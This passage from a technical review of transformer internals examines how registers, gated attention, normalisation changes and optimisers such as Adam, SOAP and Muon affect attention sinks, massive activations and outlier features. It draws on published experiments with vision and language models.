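| Four trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 |
| One untrained register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 |

The first and last rows describe the same model with the same weights, so the benefit comes from moving the outliers and not from another effect of training with registers. Comparisons between separately trained models don't isolate the cause as well. Jiang and colleagues point out that the slightly higher ImageNet accuracy with trained registers could be a chance difference between training runs.

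The untrained register also picks up global information. A linear model identified the ImageNet category from it 84.5% of the time, the same as from an original high-norm patch and above the 73.3% for a patch at the centre of the image. *YARD* (2026), a method for reducing false statements by models that describe images, uses untrained registers as a deliberately poor view of the image, because they preserve its general content but little local detail.

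Jiang and colleagues could also move outliers onto chosen patches, which shows how an outlier affects the token that holds it. CLIP often misclassifies a photo when someone writes the name of a different object across it. On about 1,000 such photos, the text caused a misclassification 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the patches with text reduced this to 7.5%, about as low as covering the text with its average colour (7.6%).

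An outlier can therefore suppress the content of its own token, probably in part because normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates. This differs somewhat from the noise suppression that Bagiński and colleagues had in mind. The outliers removed the text because Jiang and colleagues placed them on the patches containing it, and they would have removed useful content from those patches just as effectively.

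In their last experiment, they removed the large values instead of moving them. Setting the chosen neurons to zero cut OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head a fixed extra key and value, calculated by averaging those of the untrained register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm token remained in any layer.

This model formed its massive activations during ordinary training and lost a lot of accuracy without them, but a constant in each head restored all of it. For this task, the model evidently needed the large values' effect on attention, not the values themselves. Jiang and colleagues call the method preliminary and tested it only on ImageNet classification with one model.

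A dummy token evidently doesn't prevent outlier features, which are distinct from massive activations. In the large MAE model, which has a dummy token, Sun and colleagues found no massive activations, but coordinate 927 was large on every token. Moving large values from one token to another wouldn't help with such a coordinate.

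## Does gated attention hold up in large models?

Gating each attention head's output has removed most attention sinks and massive activations in language models with up to 15 billion parameters, and the gated models predict text at least as well as ordinary ones. Most of the evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants of a 15-billion-parameter model and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The largest model Bondarenko and colleagues gated in 2023 had 1.3 billion parameters.

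The 15B model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has 128 feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only 8 of them for each token, so about 2.5 billion parameters are active at a time. The 1.7B models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token.

### Five places for a gate

The gate multiplies a vector $Y$ by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$Y' = Y \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(XW_\theta)$$

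Here $X$ is the token's vector after normalisation and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. Qiu and colleagues tried the gate in five places: on the queries, the keys, the value vectors, each head's output, and the attention block's final output, after a matrix has combined the heads.

A gate on a value vector depends on the token that supplies the value, so it shrinks that token's contribution to every later token in the same way. A gate on a head's output depends instead on the attending token.

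The 2023 gate also acted on each head's output, but it computed just one number per head, from only 64 coordinates of the token's vector. The main Qwen version uses the whole vector to compute a separate number for each of the head's 128 output coordinates, so it can let through part of the output and block the rest. Qiu and colleagues also tested a version with one number per head, which is closer to the 2023 design.

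### Better predictions at the same size

A gate adds parameters, and larger models usually predict better anyway, so Qiu and colleagues also enlarged the ordinary 15B model in three other ways for comparison. They trained every version on 400 billion tokens.

| Change to the 15B model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50 | 5.979 | 59.8 |
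| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.5 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.8 |
| Gate on head outputs, per coordinate | 201 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| Gate on head outputs, per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Gate on values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.2 |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.7 |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.2 |
| Gate on final output | 100 | 6.017 | 59.4 |

Extra size doesn't explain the improvement. Adding 201 million parameters as query heads lowered perplexity by 0.073, while adding the same number as gates lowered it by 0.265. The gate with one number per head did almost as well and added only 1.6 million parameters. Gating increased running time by less than 2%. But on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the model with the main gate scored 62.2%, lower than the 63.2% scored by the model with four more experts.

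In the dense models, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the total parameter count the same. The gains were mostly smaller.

| Dense 1.7B model | Peak learning rate | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, 400 billion tokens | 0.004 | 7.499 | 7.404 |
| 28 layers, 3.5 trillion tokens | 0.0045 | 6.180 | 6.130 |
| 48 layers, 400 billion tokens | 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
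| 48 layers, 400 billion tokens | 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 48 layers, 1 trillion tokens | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 48 layers, 1 trillion tokens | 0.008 | Diverged | 7.078 |

After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gated model's perplexity was 0.8% lower, compared with 4.4% lower for the 15B model. The 3.6% gain after 1 trillion tokens may be partly due to a baseline that performed poorly, since the ordinary 48-layer model's perplexity fell only from 7.421 to 7.363 with two and a half times as much text and a batch size four times as large. Qiu and colleagues report one result for each design, so small differences could be due to chance.

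Two independent studies found smaller gains. In their 2026 study of spikes and sinks, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity was 10.1 for the ordinary model, 10.0 with a gate for each coordinate and 10.1 with a gate for each head. *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) reports a small test with two random seeds and gates that can also take negative values. After 4.6 billion tokens, perplexity was 6.790 without a gate, 6.771 with a gate on the head outputs and 6.759 with a gate on the values. Both gated versions beat the ungated one at all eight points where the researchers compared them, but the value gate did better than the output gate, the opposite of what the Qwen team found.

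### Faster training and longer texts

The gate also lets a model train at a higher learning rate. At a rate of 0.008, the ordinary 48-layer model ended with a much worse perplexity in the shorter run and failed completely in the longer one, while the gated model trained normally in both. The higher rate barely changed the gated model's perplexity, which was slightly worse after 400 billion tokens (7.288 to 7.325) and slightly better after 1 trillion (7.101 to 7.078). Its scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose in both runs.

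Qiu and colleagues suggest that gating makes training more stable because smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. This may not be the full explanation, judging by their follow-up test. They clipped the output of every attention and feed-forward block in the ordinary model, first to ±300 and then to ±100, before adding it to the residual stream, but the model still had trouble converging at a learning rate of 0.008. Normalising each block's output did let it converge, with a perplexity of 7.407, so limiting large values can help.

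The largest difference between gated and ordinary models appeared on long texts. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens, and extended their context length to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales a model's position encoding. The table gives scores on RULER, a benchmark that tests how well models find and use information in long texts.

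| Text length (tokens) | Ordinary, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the two models scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens, so sinks apparently did little harm within the length the models had trained on. After the extension, the ordinary model lost more than half its score at that length. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the ordinary model relies on sinks to adjust its attention, and that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes. A gate instead computes its values from the token's vector. The hypothesis fits the result, and if it is correct, a sink is a more fragile way than a gate to control a head's output.

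### Which outliers disappear

In the ordinary 15B model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in layer 21. With the main gate, those figures fell to 4.8% and 4%. The table compares the gates that Qiu and colleagues examined most closely. In it, "largest value" means the highest activation in each layer's output, averaged over layers.

| Gate in the 15B model | Attention to first token | Largest value | Average gate value | Perplexity |
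|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | – | 6.026 |
| On head outputs, per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 0.116 | 5.761 |
| On head outputs, per head | 7.3% | 98 | 0.172 | 5.792 |
| On head outputs, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 0.271 | 5.801 |
| On values | 29.7% | 125 | 0.221 | 5.820 |
| On head outputs, limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 0.653 | 5.900 |
| On head outputs, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 0.335 | 5.917 |

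The gate on values cut the largest activation by almost 90% but left nearly 30% of attention on the first token. The shared gate had a similar but weaker effect. The paper's appendix describes the shared gate's outliers as comparable to the baseline's, which doesn't fit these averages. The value gate's results show that attention sinks can survive without massive activations of the usual size.

No gate in the study removed attention sinks while leaving massive activations in place. Sun and colleagues did so without a gate, by training a model only on predictions late in long texts.

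A gate apparently removes sinks only if it can close almost completely, and can do so for some heads and tokens but not others. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, which measured the share of heads with a sink, supports this in a different model.

| Gate in the 7B model | Heads with a sink | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Per coordinate | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
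| Per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One for the whole token | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Per coordinate, same for every input | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Depends only on the token's embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

The embedding is the token's starting vector, before the model adds any context. A gate computed only from the embedding can't take the rest of the text into account. With this gate, many of the sinks remained and the largest value fell by half. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is a kind of gate, which ordinary models learn because they have no other way to adjust a head's output to its context.

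Measurements of head outputs also suggest that the gate replaces the attention sink as the means of keeping these outputs small. Qiu and colleagues found that the average magnitude of the outputs was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The average was similarly small in the ordinary model, which has no gate. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) similarly describes the gate as a way for a head to perform an approximate no-op without sending attention to an empty token.

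### Could the gains hide a loss?

Because the gate is a substitute, its other benefits could mask a small loss from losing outliers. If losing outliers raised perplexity by 0.05 and the gate lowered it by 0.315 for other reasons, perplexity would still improve by the observed 0.265.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to non-linearity and sparsity. An ordinary head multiplies token vectors by a value matrix, averages them, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Without a non-linear step between them, the two matrices act as a single matrix, which is limited because everything passes through only 128 coordinates. Adding a gate between them allows computations that no single matrix can perform. The gate is also sparse, meaning that most of its values are close to zero, so it can filter out context that is irrelevant to the current token.

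The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 helps separate the effect of removing outliers from the gate's other effects. It has the same position and number of parameters as the main gate and is still non-linear, but it can't close. It kept nearly all the outliers and lowered perplexity by 0.126. Allowing the gate to close removed the outliers and lowered perplexity by a further 0.139. Any harm from losing the outliers was therefore smaller than the benefit of a gate that can close. The experiment can't rule out some harm, because the gate's range and the outliers changed together.

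It would be more informative to compare two gated models that perform equally well but differ in their outliers. The per-head and shared gates come close to this. Their perplexities were 5.792 and 5.801, while the first token received 7.3% of attention with the per-head gate and 30.1% with the shared gate. In the 7B models, the per-coordinate and embedding gates both reached a perplexity of 10.0, but their largest values were 202 and 1,966. These pairs suggest that removing the remaining outliers did little or no harm to performance. But the gates in each pair also differ in what they can compute, and two perplexities that both round to 10.0 could differ by almost 1%.

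Some of the other controls don't support the non-linearity explanation as well as Qiu and colleagues suggest. They credit non-linearity for the improvement from the gate that is the same for every input. But multiplying by a fixed number is linear, and folding those numbers into the output matrix would give exactly the same model. Perplexity with this gate was still 0.109 lower than the baseline's. The gate may have changed how training progressed, or the difference may be chance. Sun and colleagues found no improvement from the same kind of gate. If a change that adds no new computation can move perplexity by 0.1, these experiments can't rule out that removing outliers makes it a few hundredths worse.

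Another control added a linear function of the token's vector to the head outputs and lowered perplexity to 5.882, again without any non-linearity between the two matrices. Normalising each head's output, which is non-linear, lowered it to 5.847, two-thirds of the main gate's improvement, with almost no extra parameters. Qiu and colleagues don't report whether this model had sinks. If it did, most of the gate's benefit could come without removing them. Otherwise, it would be a second design that performs better without sinks, and its heads can't easily output nothing because normalisation scales small outputs back up.

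Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, object that sparsity describes the gate's effect but doesn't explain why the gate suppresses sinks in particular. They compared head outputs before and after the gate in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs vary together in a recognisable pattern. After every coordinate was scaled to the same spread, the patterns most closely aligned with sinks kept 74.0% of their strength through the gate, while the least aligned kept 94.5%. Replacing each head's gate values with their average nearly removed this difference (95.7% and 99.0%).

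The selectivity depends on the scaling, since without scaling both kinds of pattern kept between 4 and 5% of their strength. The selectivity also can't be the main reason sinks fail to form. In the 15B model, a gate with a single number per head can't control individual coordinates, yet it removed nearly as much attention from the first token as the main gate did.

Kim and colleagues' analysis of training may be more relevant. A gate that shrinks a head's output also shrinks the gradients that flow back through it to the sink's value vector, and they measured this reduction at the first token. McClendon and colleagues tested the proposal that massive activations form during training to keep the first token's gradients small. If that proposal is right, massive activations are less necessary in a gated model. The gate would then replace both their function during training and the no-ops that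 sinks provide in the finished model.

### From research models to Qwen3-Next

Alibaba soon put the gate into a much larger model, Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The gate is in the quarter of its layers that use standard attention. The others use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. In its announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, Alibaba Cloud credits the gate with helping to eliminate attention sinks and massive activations. The developers also changed many other things, including the experts and the normalisation layers, and published no comparison with an ungated version, so the model's good scores are little evidence of the gate's effect.

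Qwen3-Next still has an outlier feature, in coordinate 1572. The comparisons by Qiu and colleagues couldn't have detected it because they recorded only the largest value in each layer, not how often the same coordinate was large. The success of gated attention is therefore evidence about sinks and massive activations, but not about outlier features.

The Qwen team's paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the selection committee expected developers to adopt the idea widely (NeurIPS, 2025). Alibaba kept combining gated attention with Gated DeltaNet from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that the gate matters more in such models because so few of their layers can look back over the whole text, so wasting attention on a sink does more harm. Other researchers have also used gated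 attention, including in *ZetaGPT* (2026), an openly described language-model design, and in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026).

Published comparisons haven't kept up with this adoption. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the Qwen team's evidence stops at 15 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, and that newer models differ in architecture as well as context length. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early preview of the Qwen4 design, replaces its standard attention layers with sparse attention, in which each token attends to at most 2,051 positions. LMSYS describes a new gate in this model that controls what each block reads from the residual stream, but doesn't say whether the attention layers keep their old gate.

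## What do changes to normalisation and the optimiser achieve?

Gates, softmax constants and registers mainly affect attention sinks and massive activations, and often leave outlier features in place. Changing how a model normalises its vectors, or how the optimiser updates its weights, does reduce outlier features, usually with little or no loss in quality. The most thorough evidence comes from the 2024 study by He and colleagues, who trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. But some of these changes may spread large values over many coordinates instead of removing them.

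### Simpler normalisation layers don't help

Kovaleva and colleagues had found BERT's outliers through the learned scale and shift in LayerNorm, but He and colleagues found that simplifying the normalisation layer didn't prevent outliers. They compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version of RMSNorm with no learned parameters, in models of 130 million parameters trained on computer code. All of them developed outliers, and the version without learned parameters had the highest kurtosis. Placing the layers after each block's addition to the residual stream, instead of before the block, didn't prevent outliers either. The paper describes peak kurtosis as more than 10,000 times its starting value, which can't be right for the measure as defined, because its range is only 1 to 768 in a model of this width.

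Elhage and colleagues got the same result in 2023 and concluded that normalisation layers weren't the cause. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because every version still divides a vector by its own size, and testing the effect of that division requires removing it.

### What the Outlier Protected block replaces

Models without normalisation layers usually train slowly or fail, so He and colleagues designed a block that provides the layers' benefits in other ways. They call it the Outlier Protected block:

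$$\hat{x} = x + \beta\,\mathrm{Attention}(x) \qquad\quad x_{\text{out}} = \hat{x} + \beta\,\mathrm{FeedForward}(\alpha\hat{x})$$

The factor $\beta$ is less than 1 and scales down every update. In an ordinary model, the residual stream grows as blocks add to it, but normalisation gives each block an input of constant size, so successive updates become smaller relative to the stream. Without normalisation, the updates would grow along with the stream, and $\beta$ prevents this. In 24-layer models, $\beta$ started at 0.1 and was trainable.

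The second replacement controls the attention scores. Without normalisation, doubling every token's vector doubles the queries and keys, which quadruples the scores. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 would become 12, 0 and 0, raising the largest attention weight from 0.91 to 0.99999. If scores keep growing, each token attends to only one other token, a failure called entropy collapse. The usual remedy is QK-Norm, which normalises each query and key separately. With 64 coordinates per head and no learned scale, it keeps scores between −8 and 8.

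The optional factor $\alpha$ is a constant that brings the feed-forward block's input to a typical size of about 1.

The block therefore still has some normalisation, and a large value in the residual stream can affect attention scores through QK-Norm. But it can't shrink the other coordinates on their way into the value vectors or the feed-forward block, where outlier-driven rescaling would have much of its effect.

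The score control was essential. Without it, a 320-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 16.6, compared with 16.2 for the full design, and needed a numerically safer softmax computation to avoid failing. Training without the score control at a lower, stable learning rate gave a perplexity of 17.4. In the models trained on code, removing the score control caused entropy collapse, and training failed. Limiting the scores with tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs, also worked, but the 320M model did slightly worse with it (16.4) than with QK-Norm.

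He and colleagues also built the design one step at a time. The table shows the highest kurtosis reached during training at the input to the second block, averaged over three seeds. "Token similarity" measures how alike different tokens' vectors are, from 0 for unrelated vectors to 1 for identical ones.

| Design, 130M parameters | Peak kurtosis | Peak token similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary block with RMSNorm | 131.8 | 0.72 |
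| + scaled-down updates | 46.4 | 0.47 |
| + QK-Norm | 12.7 | 0.24 |
| − normalisation before the feed-forward block | 11.8 | 0.29 |
| − normalisation before queries and keys | 6.4 | 0.27 |
| − normalisation before values (Outlier Protected) | 4.3 | 0.17 |

Kurtosis had already fallen by 90% before any normalisation layers were removed. Much of the block's success therefore comes from what it adds rather than from removing normalisation, although the effects might differ if the changes were made in another order. The results also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.2 for the model that had QK-Norm and all the ordinary layers.

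A separate test shows that normalisation does contribute to outlier features. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model made of Outlier Protected blocks, He and colleagues put back one LayerNorm just before the output. Kurtosis rose in the last few blocks before that layer but hardly changed in earlier ones. Perplexity rose by 0.1.

### How well the protected models predict

On a collection of books, the new block matched or slightly beat the ordinary one at three sizes.

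| Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 3.3 billion | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 320M | 3.3 billion | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1.2B | 4.2 billion | 13.9 | 13.9 |

These comparisons slightly favour the new design, because QK-Norm can improve an ordinary model too. At 320M parameters, adding it to the ordinary block lowered perplexity from 16.2 to 16.0, which is about 1% better than the protected model's perplexity. The difference could be due to chance, but the ordinary block with QK-Norm is the fairer baseline.

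He and colleagues did very little tuning in their larger runs and used settings chosen for the ordinary model. Their 1.2B protected model, trained on 90 billion tokens, closely matched the ordinary model's loss, and its kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout. At 7 billion parameters, the losses also matched, and peak kurtosis averaged over the layers was under 10 for the protected model and over 600 for the ordinary one. But this run used only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion for a model of this size. The 7B result therefore shows that outliers aren't needed early in training, when they are already extreme in the ordinary model, but not whether they become useful later.

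The 90-billion-token run is stronger evidence, since the same rule gives only about 24 billion tokens for a model with 1.2B parameters. Both long comparisons measure only loss, so they don't test whether the protected models adapt equally well to new tasks. That matters because clipped softmax improved BERT's perplexity but made the model perform much worse after fine-tuning.

The choice of block matters less in image models. With 86 million parameters, the protected model classified 79.5% of ImageNet photos correctly and the ordinary one 78.7%. An ordinary model with scaled-down updates scored 79.3%, so most of the gain probably came from the scaling. The ordinary model's kurtosis peaked at only about 20 and ended training below the protected model's.

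### Why Adam favours single coordinates

Adam, the optimiser used for most transformers, gives every weight its own step size:

$$\text{step} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The constant $\epsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.000001. Plain gradient descent would move the first weight a million times as far as the second, but Adam moves both by almost exactly $\eta$.

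Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a coordinate with small but consistent gradients can keep growing as fast as one with larger gradients. Because Adam does this separately for each weight, the growth tends to occur along individual coordinates rather than arbitrary directions in the residual stream. This fits Kaul and colleagues' finding that the coordinates with the largest weights in GPT-2 had unusually small squared gradients.

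It also fits the effect of changing $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the step for the second weight falls to about $0.09\eta$, while the first weight's step hardly changes. In their 130M models, He and colleagues found that raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ steadily reduced kurtosis, and values below the top of that range didn't noticeably slow training. But at 7 billion parameters, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ made training much slower, although it brought the ordinary model's peak kurtosis below 10. The slowdown doesn't show that the outliers were useful, because a larger $\epsilon$ also reduces the adaptivity that makes Adam fast, and the protected model had equally low kurtosis without slowing down.

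Lower learning rates also reduced outliers. Cutting the peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 in a small model lowered kurtosis without harming convergence. To explain this, He and colleagues split the change in kurtosis at each training step into parts. One part grows with the square of the step size and can only increase the fourth power of the activations. That part drove most of the growth in the ordinary model, and it shrinks quickly when steps are smaller. This explanation applies to training without momentum. With momentum, which most real training uses, the part proportional to the step size was larger.

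The most direct test of Adam's role is to change the coordinates it works in. The optimiser SOAP rotates the weights into new coordinates, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. Unlike OrthoAdam's fixed random rotation, SOAP's rotation comes from the gradients and changes during training. SOAP greatly reduced kurtosis even in models with ordinary normalisation. AdaFactor, which also gives each weight its own step size, produced outliers in its standard form but far fewer after a similar rotation. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar effect with random rotations.

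Plain gradient descent is too slow for most transformers, but it matched Adam's training speed on a simple image-classification task. Kurtosis fell during training with gradient descent, whereas with Adam it peaked at around 40 in some layers.

### Do rotated optimisers remove large values or spread them?

Like OrthoAdam, SOAP could lower kurtosis by spreading a large value over many coordinates instead of removing it. He and colleagues derived an equation that helps to distinguish these cases, although they used it for another purpose. They wanted to explain why outliers tend to appear where different tokens' vectors have become alike. Rearranged slightly, it is

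$$\frac{\mathrm{Kurt}}{d} + \frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{i\neq j} c_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\rho_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the number of coordinates, and all values are scaled so that their average square is 1. The term $\rho_{\alpha\beta}$ on the right is the similarity between two tokens' vectors, and $c_{ij}$ on the left measures how strongly two coordinates vary together. If tokens become more alike, the right side grows, so kurtosis or how strongly coordinates vary together must increase too.

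For example, if every token has the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), the tokens are identical and one coordinate is an outlier, whereas tokens that all have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) are just as alike but have no outlier.

In an ordinary 1.2B model trained with Adam, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar tokens. Its kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and its average similarity above 0.8, and both rose and fell at about the same time. This correlation doesn't show which came first. He and colleagues suggest that growing similarity encourages outliers, but a coordinate that is large on every token makes the tokens alike by itself. The equation implies only that extreme outliers come with similar tokens. At this model's width of 2,048, a kurtosis of 1,000 requires an average squared similarity of at least 0.49.

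With SOAP and the rotated version of AdaFactor, tokens were more alike than with ordinary Adam or AdaFactor, yet kurtosis was much lower because the coordinates varied together. This is what we would expect if a few directions still dominated the residual stream without lining up with single coordinates. If similarity is 0.7, one direction must account for at least 49% of the vectors' total squared size. A model trained with SOAP could therefore have low kurtosis and still use outlier-driven rescaling.

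The Outlier Protected block seems to remove large values more thoroughly than SOAP does. Its peak similarity of 0.17 means no direction accounted for more than about 17% of the total squared size at the point where He and colleagues measured it. In the ordinary block, the similarity was 0.72, which means one direction accounted for at least half. Matching an ordinary model's performance with the protected block is therefore better evidence that a model can do without outlier features than matching it with SOAP, at least for models trained with Adam.

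### Separating the block from the optimiser

He and colleagues compared three blocks under five training settings, using OPT-125m and the same data as Bondarenko and colleagues. Each setting includes the changes in the rows above it, except that SOAP uses the original $\epsilon$. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training.

| Block and training setting | Kurtosis | Perplexity, full precision | Perplexity, W8A8 |
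|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary block** | | | |
| 2023 settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| **2023 gate** | | | |
| 2023 settings | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 |
| No dropout | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 |
| Higher learning rate | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Larger $\epsilon$ | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 |
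| SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| **Outlier Protected block** | | | |
| 2023 settings | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| No dropout | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 |
| Higher learning rate | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Larger $\epsilon$ | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
| SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Changing either the block or the optimiser prevented most of the damage from quantisation. With the 2023 settings, the protected block alone reduced kurtosis from 25.6 to 3.6. Of the optimiser settings, only SOAP made the ordinary block usable in 8 bits. With both changes, quantisation raised perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation layers and Adam's use of a separate step size for each parameter.

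The gate was more sensitive to training settings. Without dropout, the model's full-precision perplexity improved from 15.63 to 15.08, but kurtosis rose from 4.5 to 28.8 and quantisation raised perplexity by 3.6 points instead of 0.6. A larger $\epsilon$ reduced that increase to 0.8 points. The gate's success in 2023 therefore depended partly on dropout, which made the full-precision model worse.

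The full-precision results don't suggest that outlier features improve predictions much. With SOAP, the three blocks had kurtosis of 1.2, 5.1 and 16.7, and perplexities of 14.71, 14.80 and 14.65 respectively. The gated model had higher kurtosis than the protected one in all five settings, and slightly better perplexity in four. The largest difference in perplexity was 0.11, or less than 1%. A gate can help in other ways, so even this small advantage may not come from the outliers. The published standard deviations are for repeated quantisation, not repeated training, so they don't show how much full-precision perplexity varies between training runs.

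Kurtosis is also an imperfect predictor of how well a model compresses. In the ordinary model, a larger $\epsilon$ reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but W8A8 perplexity rose from 59 to 216.

### Training on a trillion tokens with Muon

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the longest training run without outlier features in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as He and colleagues used in their longest run.

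Their method starts with Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It adjusts the running average of the gradients so that the update has about the same strength in every direction. Rotating the coordinates beforehand would only rotate the update, so nothing in Muon's update rule favours single coordinates. Muon also needs much less computation per step than most optimisers that use information about whole matrices.

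Muon can't remove every source of special coordinates, which is probably why Park and colleagues combine it with two other changes. One is to the RMSNorm layers, which ordinarily learn a separate scale for each coordinate and so can amplify some of them with any optimiser. Park and colleagues use a single scale for the whole vector instead. Kaul and colleagues had found the same change necessary with OrthoAdam.

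The third part is a learned matrix applied to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. Even when developers use Muon, they commonly train the embeddings with Adam, so large values could still form there. The matrix can spread these values across the coordinates before they enter the residual stream.

The finished model had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. Excess kurtosis is ordinary kurtosis minus 3, so a bell curve scores 0. After aggressive 4-bit quantisation, the finished model averaged 35.7 on ten tests, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5. Training took only 2% longer. Park and colleagues conclude that outliers result from how developers train language models and are not inherent to them.

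That conclusion is convincing for outliers in single coordinates. But the 4-bit scores depend on both how good each model was before compression and how much compression damaged it, so they can't show whether the outlier-free model was worse at full precision. The models were also trained with different optimisers, and Muon's own benefits could hide a small loss in quality. As with SOAP, low kurtosis doesn't rule out a dominant direction, and the stated purpose of the method's third part is redistribution.

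### Where the protected block failed

Low-precision *training* is a harder test than compressing a finished model, because errors can build up over many thousands of steps. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) trained models in FP8, an 8-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. Most FP8 methods keep the attention calculation in 16 bits, but theirs does it in 8 bits too and leaves only the model's output layer in 16.

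The Outlier Protected block diverged early under these conditions (its loss shot up and training failed). The learned scales inside QK-Norm had grown out of control. Holding them constant let training continue until the learning rate began to fall, at about 42 billion tokens, when the model diverged again. Outliers were largest in the last layers, where the updates from all the earlier blocks had added up.

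Hernández-Cano and colleagues' design, called FOG, trained successfully only when they added an RMSNorm after each attention and feed-forward block, just before the block's output joins the residual stream. The blocks read the residual stream without normalising it first, so a large value in the stream can't shrink the other coordinates before they enter a block. Within a single block's output, one large value can still shrink the rest, because the RMSNorm rescales them together.

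The baseline for FOG is a model based on Llama 3 and trained in 16 bits. Each score is an average over nine language tests. The two FOG variants use different activation functions in the feed-forward block.

| Model | Training tokens | Trained in 16 bits | Trained in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama design, 390M | 50 billion | 39.8 | – |
| FOG-max, 390M | 50 billion | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| FOG-opt, 390M | 50 billion | 40.9 | 40.4 |
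| Llama design, 1.5B | 125 billion | 46.1 | Diverged |
| FOG-max, 1.5B | 125 billion | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| FOG-opt, 1.5B | 125 billion | 45.7 | 46.0 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the three designs performed about equally well in 16 bits, given a margin of error of 0.3 points on each average. FOG-max's lead over the Llama model at 390 million parameters is less reliable than it looks, because it comes entirely from one set of school science questions, on which Llama scored 15 points lower. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, because FOG uses an ungated feed-forward block, chosen because gated versions amplify outliers.

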